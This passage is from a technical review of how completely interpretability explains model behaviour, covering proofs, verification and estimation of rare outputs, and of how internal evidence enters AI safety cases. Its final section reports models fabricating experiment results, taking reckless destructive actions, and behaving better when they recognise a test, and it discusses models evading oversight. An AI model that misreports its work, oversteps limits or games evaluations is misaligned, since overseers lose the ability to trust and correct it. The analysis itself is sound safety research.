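| 189 named heads | From another prompt with the same labels | 1.44 | 2.40 |

When the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages over natural text, the 67 heads keep none of the margin. Keeping random heads or no heads gives about the same result, so the test doesn't separate good sets from bad ones and isn't evidence against the explanation. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the study's own prompts were. Replacing about a thousand heads' outputs with these averages gave the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive.

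With values from a matched prompt, the test does distinguish the named heads from random ones. Gao and Gao had added 12 heads by then, so the set of heads and the replacement values changed together. The 79 heads kept 49% of the margin on symbol labels and 59% on rare words. The matching has to be strict, because replacement values from prompts with a different pair of labels moved the results by up to a nat, more than the entire margin on symbol labels. The first version of the experiment contained this mistake.

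The last row adds another 110 heads, which the researchers found by using meaningful words as labels. The resulting 189 heads more than double the intact model's margin, because the heads left out lower it on balance. With averages over matched prompts, the margin rises further. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the larger set does worse if faithfulness means staying close to the full model, as it did for the IOI circuit. Its margin on symbol labels differs from the intact model's by 0.89 nats, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads.

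The test also covers only part of the computation. Every position before the last ran normally, including the label tokens, where the model stores the class of each example. The result is therefore about how the model reads this information from those tokens. Evidence for how the information gets there comes from other experiments.

An accounting divides what happened in the intact model into contributions that add up to 100% whether or not the explanation is right, so that total shouldn't be reported as the share of the behavior explained. The accounting is still useful for finding components to test. A wrong explanation can fail a test, because the test checks what the explanation predicts will happen after the model is changed.

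### What a claim of absence requires

Incomplete coverage is most serious when a researcher claims that a model lacks something. To show that no component does X, the researcher needs a complete list of components, a check that reliably detects X in each one, and a bound on what anything outside the list can do.

It's easy to list every head or neuron in a model, but a single neuron may take part in so many computations that it's hard to say what it does. The idea of listing all of a model's *features* for safety goes back at least to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). The paper suggested that such a list would be a significant step toward showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. Later work calls this approach enumerative safety.

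Researchers can now produce very long lists, but they can't show that any of them is complete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. Dictionaries for that model explained at least 65% of the activation variance in a middle layer. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted a curve to the unexplained share as the number of features $n$ grows:

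$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

The curve gives an unexplained share of 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. If it continued to hold beyond that, adding more features would never bring the share below 18.6%, but this limit is an extrapolation and other methods might do better.

The lists aren't unique either. Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44% to 68% of the features in one dictionary had a match in another trained on the same model. Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

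The second requirement, a reliable check, is hard to meet because of absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one's job. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B for words that begin with S. It did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word carried the first-letter information instead. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss such cases. Automatic descriptions of features don't provide much assurance either, since dictionaries whose directions stayed partly or wholly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

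False alarms matter as well when the list is long. With 34 million features, a check that wrongly flags one in a thousand would leave 34,000 for people to examine. The model should also have some features related to the behavior. A model that can follow a story about a liar presumably represents deception, so a useful claim would be that it doesn't use this representation to deceive its users.

Even a perfect check of single components can miss a behavior spread over many of them. When Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B separately, the margin never changed by more than 0.12 nats. Removing together the 24 heads ranked as most strongly opposing the answer raised the margin by 1.90 nats on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The claim that no single component does something is therefore much weaker than the claim that the model doesn't do it.

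The third requirement is a bound on the effect of the remainder, and high average coverage can't replace it. In the example with 100 components, explaining A would leave only 1.1% of the activation variance unexplained, but that 1.1% produces the entire margin. The bound has to apply to the output and hold on every input the claim covers.

### A reporting template

A coverage report needs at least four entries. The last column fills them in for the IOI circuit, using results from earlier sections.

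| Entry | What to state | IOI circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The quantity explained, its size and the inputs | Average margin of 3.56 on sentences from 15 templates |
| Share | How much remains in a test, and the type of ablation | 87% with the other heads mean-ablated |
| Worst case | The largest known failure, and how hard anyone looked for it | KL divergence of 8.83 from the model, in a search of a million prompt pairs |
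| Remainder | What the explanation leaves out or leaves running, and a bound on its effect | 118 heads left out and all MLP blocks left running, with no bound |

The worst case comes from a separate study that used a different score and different replacement values, so it can't be subtracted from the 87%. Ideally, all four entries would use the same score and the same type of ablation.

Researchers should report the share with a confidence interval and the result for a random set of the same size. Without a random set for comparison, the test on natural-text averages would have been impossible to interpret. Researchers should also state whether the total is net or absolute. For an explanation built from features, the remainder includes the error term, any frozen attention patterns and whatever the researcher pruned from the graph. Where nobody has searched for a worst case or bounded the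 remainder, researchers should write "unknown", because readers may take a missing entry to mean there was nothing to report.

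## Proving or estimating a bound on what is left out

The IOI circuit leaves out 118 attention heads, and its discoverers gave no bound on what those heads can do together. Such a bound is hard to get even when every omitted part is tiny. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 terms that each change the margin by at most 0.01, while the explained part gives the right answer a margin of 2. If all the terms push against the answer, they subtract 10. A proof has to allow for that case, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. If each term instead has an independent random sign, most of them cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of

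$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3 .$$

The chance that they subtract 2 or more is then at most about two in a billion, so a researcher who assumes independence would conclude that the answer is safe.

Redundant components make that conclusion unreliable, because components that do the same job tend to respond to the same inputs. Suppose the 1,000 terms form ten groups of 100, and all the terms in a group always have the same sign. Each group then adds or subtracts 1. The standard deviation of the total rises to 3.2, and the groups together subtract more than 2 on 17% of inputs.

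A partial check is to compare the variance of the sum with the sum of the variances. The two are equal if the terms are uncorrelated. In the example with ten groups, the variance of the sum is 100 times the sum of the variances.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a model into a proof about its performance. The proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads the model's weights and outputs a number $b$. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't exceed the model's true average score:

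$$b = C(\text{weights}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{score}] .$$

The length of the proof is roughly the running time of the program. A program that runs the model on every possible input gives the exact score but takes a very long time, while one that always outputs zero finishes instantly but gives a useless bound. Someone who understands the model can write a program that checks far fewer cases and still gives a high bound.

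The program also has to account for everything the explanation omits. Gross and colleagues compare this to a "pessimal ablation", in which the omitted parts take whatever values hurt performance most, instead of zeros or averages. Because this worst case covers anything backups or counterweights could do to the score, the method doesn't require a separate search for them.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP blocks. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it has attended to. The researchers trained 151 of these models, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and wrote 102 kinds of proof. The table shows four of these kinds.

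| Proof | What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers, with a correction for parts that vary together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, uncorrected | Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

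The cubic proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on every sequence that mixes them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The sub-cubic proofs save more time by bounding parts of the model separately, but this can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes −5 when the largest number is odd and +5 when it is even, and a second part does the opposite. Their contributions always cancel, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The correction moves the second part's average contribution for each largest number into the first part, so the program bounds the two together. In the real models, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. A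 language model's counterweights would cause the same problem, because a proof that bounds them separately from the heads they oppose adds the worst case of each.

Even the cubic proof is too loose to be very informative about rare failures. Its guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows the model to fail on about 790,000 sequences, while the average model fails on about 13,000.

### Errors without structure

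Gross and colleagues identify another obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. In the product, the strongest pattern corresponds to "attend more to larger numbers" and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only this pattern causes little error.

But computing the whole product takes time, and a shorter proof has to avoid it. They therefore tried keeping only the main pattern of each matrix before multiplying. Each approximation had a small error, but they had no explanation of how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee on accuracy useless.

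Errors also compound from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the bound on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_l$ the new error that the explanation makes there. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l .$$

If each layer can triple an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound is 0.4 after four layers and more than 2,600 after twelve. In a real network, many of these errors would probably cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. Without one, no short proof could use the cancellation to lower the bound.

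### Extending the proofs

A behavior spread over hundreds of neurons can still have a compact proof if the neurons follow a common rule. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP block's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed how the block computes one from the other only by running every input.

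Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons in their main model responds mostly to a wave of one frequency $k$, shifted by some phase $\phi$. The neuron's effect on the output has almost exactly twice that phase. For each frequency, the phases are spread roughly evenly, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

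The right-hand side is the score for a possible answer $c$ and is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The error from replacing a curve with rectangles depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so Yip and colleagues could bound it without running the model on every pair of numbers. Their bound applies to the nonlinear part of the MLP block, and they treat the linear part separately.

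The integral matters for diffuse behaviors in general. A worst-case bound on 512 unrelated neurons would add up 512 separate errors. The neurons' common rule explains why their small contributions add up to the right answer, so a proof can treat them as one object.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two earlier studies that gave inconsistent explanations of the same networks, which had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group (as in modular addition). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, although Jaburi also worked on the group-operation paper.

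Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, which is a dictionary of features that describes the activations of many layers at once, using the layer-by-layer bound above. The paper's main test case is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound is non-vacuous within a single MLP layer, but for the whole model it is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

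Much of the error comes from features that interact. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 80% but increased reconstruction loss by about 20%. The trade-off was very similar in a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters. The size of the remainder therefore depends on the explanation as well as the model, so researchers can look for explanations that are easier to bound.

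### Why not certify from examples?

All these proofs use the model's weights. An evaluator without the weights could try to collect enough correct answers to rule out every other function the architecture might compute. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that a little spare capacity can make this infeasible.

The theorem concerns idealized transformers with limited numerical precision. For some functions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with input length. But if the architecture is allowed one more attention head and a slightly wider residual stream, the same function can require exponentially many examples. The extra head and width let the architecture express functions that match the correct one on every tested input but differ on others.

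This result shows why a proof about one known set of weights can be easier than a proof from behavior alone. It is a worst case over everything the larger architecture could compute, so it isn't evidence that a trained model contains such a hidden function.

### Verifying a circuit over a range

A compact proof bounds an average, so it can allow some inputs on which the model or the explanation fails. Hadad and colleagues, whose work on minimal circuits relies on a strict test of faithfulness, prove that a circuit stays close to its network on *every* input in a stated range. For a set of images $x_j$, a distance $\epsilon$ and a tolerance $\delta$, they require

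$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of some } x_j ,$$

where $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit with its other parts held at fixed values.

Existing verification software can prove statements about the output of one network over a range of inputs, but this statement compares two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy containing only the circuit into one larger network, which passes the same input to both and returns both outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the range makes the outputs differ by more than $\delta$. It often uses approximate ranges to save time, so it may fail to prove a true statement, but it allows for the approximation error and shouldn't prove a false one.

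A second version varies the replacement values. The circuit receives a fixed image, while the full network receives a second input, which can be any input in the range. The parts outside the circuit take the values they have in the full network on that second input. The guarantee covers the combinations of values that the network can produce on those inputs, so it accounts for components whose values change together and doesn't require assuming that the omitted parts are independent.

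Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits with a greedy method that removes components one at a time. One version of the search tested on sampled inputs, and the other used the verifier. They ran both versions on 100 batches of images for each of four small vision networks. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolution filters in the others.

| Images | Regions where the sampled circuit held | Components, sampled | Components, verified | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
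|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The verified circuits held on 100% of regions because the search rejects any removal it can't certify. Their size is more informative. They needed only 2% to 26% more components than the circuits found by sampling, so the sampling search had missed a faithful circuit of about the same size.

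A region fails if the circuit is wrong on even one input in it, and random sampling could easily miss that input. The low percentages for sampled circuits therefore don't mean that those circuits were wrong on most inputs. A single bad input may hardly matter to a claim about average behavior, but it disproves a claim that something never happens within the range.

The results were similar when the replacement values varied. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation held in 33% to 63% of cases, while verified circuits again held in every case and were about the same size. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 90 minutes.

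These guarantees hold only within the chosen range. A circuit verified for small changes to 100 images could fail on another image. The method is also far from working on language models, because current verifiers can't handle networks of that size. Text is a further difficulty, since replacing one word with another isn't a small continuous change like brightening a pixel.

### Estimating instead of proving

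Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around compounding errors is to estimate their typical total instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is developing methods of this kind. Its researchers describe the activations in each layer by a few statistics and calculate how the next layer changes those statistics. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they can calculate that the unit's average output is about 0.40 without running it.

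The presumption of independence means treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are related. This gives a heuristic estimate, which further evidence can overturn, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

*ARC progress update* (2025) describes ARC's goal as doing better than random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. Its researchers conjecture that analyzing a network's structure can always give estimates at least as good as those from sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. This bold conjecture would imply, for instance, that a researcher could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, given enough information about how their weights came about.

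### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is least accurate for rare events, and catastrophic failures should be rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several alternatives to sampling for estimating the probability that a particular token would get the highest logit. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and their inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

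They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always find no examples and estimate the probability as zero.

The first approach, importance sampling, favors inputs that are likely to trigger the output and reweights the results, as Asiaee's method does. The second, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a triggering input at all. Its most successful version works as follows:

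1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and record the final vector each time.
2. Split every vector into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial vectors.
4. Report the share of these that would make the target token win.

With $n = 65{,}536$, the third step produces 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. But the combinations represent the model correctly only if the two parts are independent.

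Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger in a language model might be equally hard to find. An estimate that ignored the mechanism behind the trigger could also miss the danger, because independence would be the wrong assumption.

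### Uncorrelated parts can still act together

The splitting step makes the two parts uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose two components are inactive on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and both active on the remaining one, each with its own random sign. Their correlation is zero. Both are active and positive on one input in 4,000, but if they were independent, this would happen on only one in 4 million. The variance check from the start of this section wouldn't detect this dependence either.

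In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examine this weakness on the same small transformers. Language models' activations contain extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, and this pattern can remain after the splitting step. In the paper's experiments, the method mostly overestimated the probability of rare events. Importance sampling, by contrast, often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety claim.

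Parulekar and Liu also criticize how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. To avoid infinite penalties for estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

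Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. It starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they come to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies slightly at random. It then raises the threshold and repeats the process. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that pass in each round, so if a tenth pass each time, eight rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

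When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures has reason to weight underestimates more heavily, but the earlier method's tendency to overestimate on these models doesn't guarantee that it will overestimate on another. The new method also assumes that its random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations, so the quality of its estimate depends on the quality of the fit.

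### When the presumption is right

Neurons in a wide network with random weights are only weakly correlated, which makes the network unusually well suited to statistical estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running it.

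They describe the activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. At each weight matrix, they transform the cumulants directly. At each activation function, they approximate the function with a series of polynomials and use it to calculate the new cumulants, keeping only those up to some order $K$. The first-order cumulant of the final output is their estimate of its mean.

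For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, so with $K = 3$, doubling the width reduces it about eightfold. The paper proves that, for polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small target errors, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of compute. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower than with sampling. With eight, the most detailed version ($K = 4$) did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage, but the method handles depth less well than width.

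The researchers also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using as much compute as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Drawing that many samples would usually turn up no examples at all.

The care needed to get these results is a reason to be wary of independence assumptions in general. A simpler version of the method left out terms that involve the same neuron more than once. These terms don't shrink as the network gets wider, and when they were left out, the error stopped shrinking too. The researchers found the problem through theoretical analysis and then confirmed it by experiment.

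The theorems bound the error averaged over random choices of weights, so they don't cover a network whose weights come from training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which hasn't been done yet, would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights.

One proposal is to separate the weights into a structured part that training has selected and a random part, and to presume independence only for the random part. In the example with 1,000 terms, a researcher would first identify the ten groups, then calculate a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 0.3 and see that the answer wasn't safe. The paper suggests that finding the structure will probably require information about how training proceeded, not just the final weights. *Returning to ARC*, an announcement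 by the center's executive director, calls the center's plan to detect misalignment with such explanations "an ambitious bet".

### Borrowing from physics

Physicists often have good reason to ignore small details. They can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without tracking its individual molecules. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalization, the physical theory of how a description changes with scale, to decide what an explanation of a neural network may leave out.

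A renormalization step averages over the finest details and adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating the step shows which details matter. Effects that grow are called relevant, and effects that shrink are called irrelevant. If researchers could show that neglected effects shrink in a neural network, the errors would no longer compound. For example, if each layer in the layer-by-layer bound above halved the earlier error instead of tripling it, the total would stay below 0.02 however many layers the network had.

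Applying renormalization to a neural network requires a definition of scale. In physics, scale is usually distance or energy. For a language model, candidates include context length and the strength of different patterns in the activations, but it isn't clear which, if any, would work. Greenspan and colleagues propose a research program and don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. The program has not yet produced a bound on what an interpretability method discards.

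Redundancy would be a hard test for a method of bounding what an explanation leaves out. A method that used only the intact model's output would classify a dormant backup as irrelevant, although the backup could become highly relevant if the main components were removed. A useful guarantee would have to specify the interventions it covers as well as the inputs.

### What each method guarantees

None of these papers bounds the effect of the heads left out of the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, so it is deeper than the transformers the estimates worked on and far larger than any model for which there is a useful proof covering the whole model.

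| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Largest case tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | A lower bound on the average score | A stated distribution of inputs | A whole transformer with one layer and one head; for small language models, a useful bound only within one MLP layer |
| Verified circuit | The circuit stays within a tolerance of the network throughout a range | The range covers the inputs or replacement values that matter | Small vision networks |
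| Importance sampling | An estimate that is right on average, with no firm limit on its error | The search reaches the inputs that trigger the output | Transformers with four layers |
| Activation extrapolation | No proven bound | Independent parts, or a good fit to the activations | Transformers with four layers |
| Cumulant propagation | A small squared error, averaged over random networks | Random weights, fixed depth and large width | Random MLPs of width 256 |
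| Scale-aware interpretability | Nothing yet | Neglected details lose influence at larger scales | None |

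## Using internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out how a bound on a circuit's error connects to a claim about harm, so that other people can check each step. Without that connection, a company can't use the bound to judge whether a model is safe to release.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model can't carry out a cyberattack". Evidence is test results and other established facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is usually too broad to test directly, so developers divide it into sub-claims. Each sub-claim rests on assumptions, and safety engineers call anything that would undermine a sub-claim a defeater.

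Suppose a company wants to use a language model to comment on students' essays. The original model flatters students by praising weak essays in 30% of conversations. The developer says it has removed this tendency by holding the outputs of 24 attention heads at their average values. The safety case's top claim is that the edited model's feedback is honest enough for this use.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
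|---|---|---|---|
| The edited model rarely flatters students | Its flattery rate in new conversations | The test conversations resemble real ones | A common kind of conversation with a much higher rate |
| The 24 heads matter specifically to flattery | A comparison with edits to random heads | The random sets are similar in size and depth | Random edits work about as well |
| The edited model is still useful | Its comments on good essays and its general performance | The tests cover what the company needs | The model now criticizes good essays |
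| The improvement will last | A search for backups | Nobody changes the model | An update or an unusual conversation brings the flattery back |

The top claim requires all four sub-claims. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI than for an aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a specification, so they can argue from the properties of its parts to the safety of the whole. Developers of language models discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and a supplier may update the model without telling the companies that use it. The same 24 heads could do something else after an update, so the safety case for the essay model has to name the exact version.

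### Where interpretability could fit

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted safety arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that people can defer to credible AI advisers.

Internal evidence would play a different role in each of the first three. An inability argument needs evidence that the model lacks a capability, which requires a complete list of the model's parts and a bound on whatever the list omits. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) is an inability argument, but it relies on behavioral tests of stealth and situational awareness. A control argument could use a monitor that reads the model's activations. Even without a full explanation of the model,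 the developer can measure how often the monitor misses a known kind of misbehavior. A trustworthiness argument has to show that good behavior in tests will continue elsewhere, so it helps to know whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

Also in 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of components for a future safety case. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, one on control measures, and one on an analysis of what training rewards.

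In later work, Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence. They also write that researchers can't yet interpret the internals of large networks in causal terms, which limits arguments based on individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioral tests miss.

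### What Anthropic's reports cite

Anthropic's risk reports show how it uses internal evidence in practice. The first report, a 2025 pilot, covered Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) described the report as not yet "load-bearing" under its safety policy. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. According to Anthropic, both endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

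In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that models trained in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals, and that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. Interpretability contributes to the second claim and appears again under the third as "exploratory" investigations. Its main role is to help show that the behavioral results are trustworthy.

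A calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and the tests would expose such a goal 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 1\%.$$

If the model can hide well enough to halve the detection rate to 40%, the chance after a clean result is about 3%. If it can always evade the tests, the chance stays at 5%.

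Anthropic's August 2026 risk report depends on similar reasoning. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis, sums up part of the argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". According to the analysis, the most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight.

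Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the internal evidence in more detail, in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. The researchers wanted to understand the model's intentions without trusting its written reasoning. They had some reason for caution, because the model was among the best they had tested at controlling what it writes there.

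A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a description in English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as training Claude to explain its own activations. To judge a description, the method translates it back into an activation and compares the result with the original. As with sparse autoencoders, a description could reproduce most of an activation and still omit a small part that matters.

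For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for differences between what the model represented internally and what it wrote. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said that one version won decisively "in my runs". It had not run anything, and the NLA descriptions at those words portrayed it as inventing an experiment. In another case, the descriptions repeatedly portrayed a long emotional support conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment.

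This evidence is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a set of components. Monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so they can't show how common a pattern is. All the activations came from an early snapshot, not the released model. The two examples describe what the model represented, but no intervention tested whether that representation caused the behavior.

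A positive finding needs much less coverage than a claim of absence. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5's alignment assessment, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. If that reading is right, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that the model acts recklessly only because it doesn't realize its actions are transgressive.

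### When a model recognizes the test

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported how often internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was linked to a concrete choice or action. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

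These percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main objection, and it matters because the size of the effect determines how far to discount the behavioral results. Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behavior were modest.

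A small experiment suggests that the effect can now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a behavioral benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one unusual environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But an assessor who saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the sentence.

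A short assessment can miss a model's worst problems even if it includes inspecting the model's internals. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour testing period before the company made the model available in its internal agentic tools. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 assessments in parallel, but the most concerning behaviors emerged only later.

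In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The estimate was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that estimate but describes the company's risk assessments generally as "a function of vibes". He means that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment with no explicit rule connecting the two. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

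### Which guarantee supports which sub-claim

The guarantees from earlier sections could make it more explicit how the evidence supports the conclusion. Each guarantee supports a narrow sub-claim and depends on an assumption that an assessor can check.

| Guarantee | Can support | Can't support | What the assessor must check |
|---|---|---|---|
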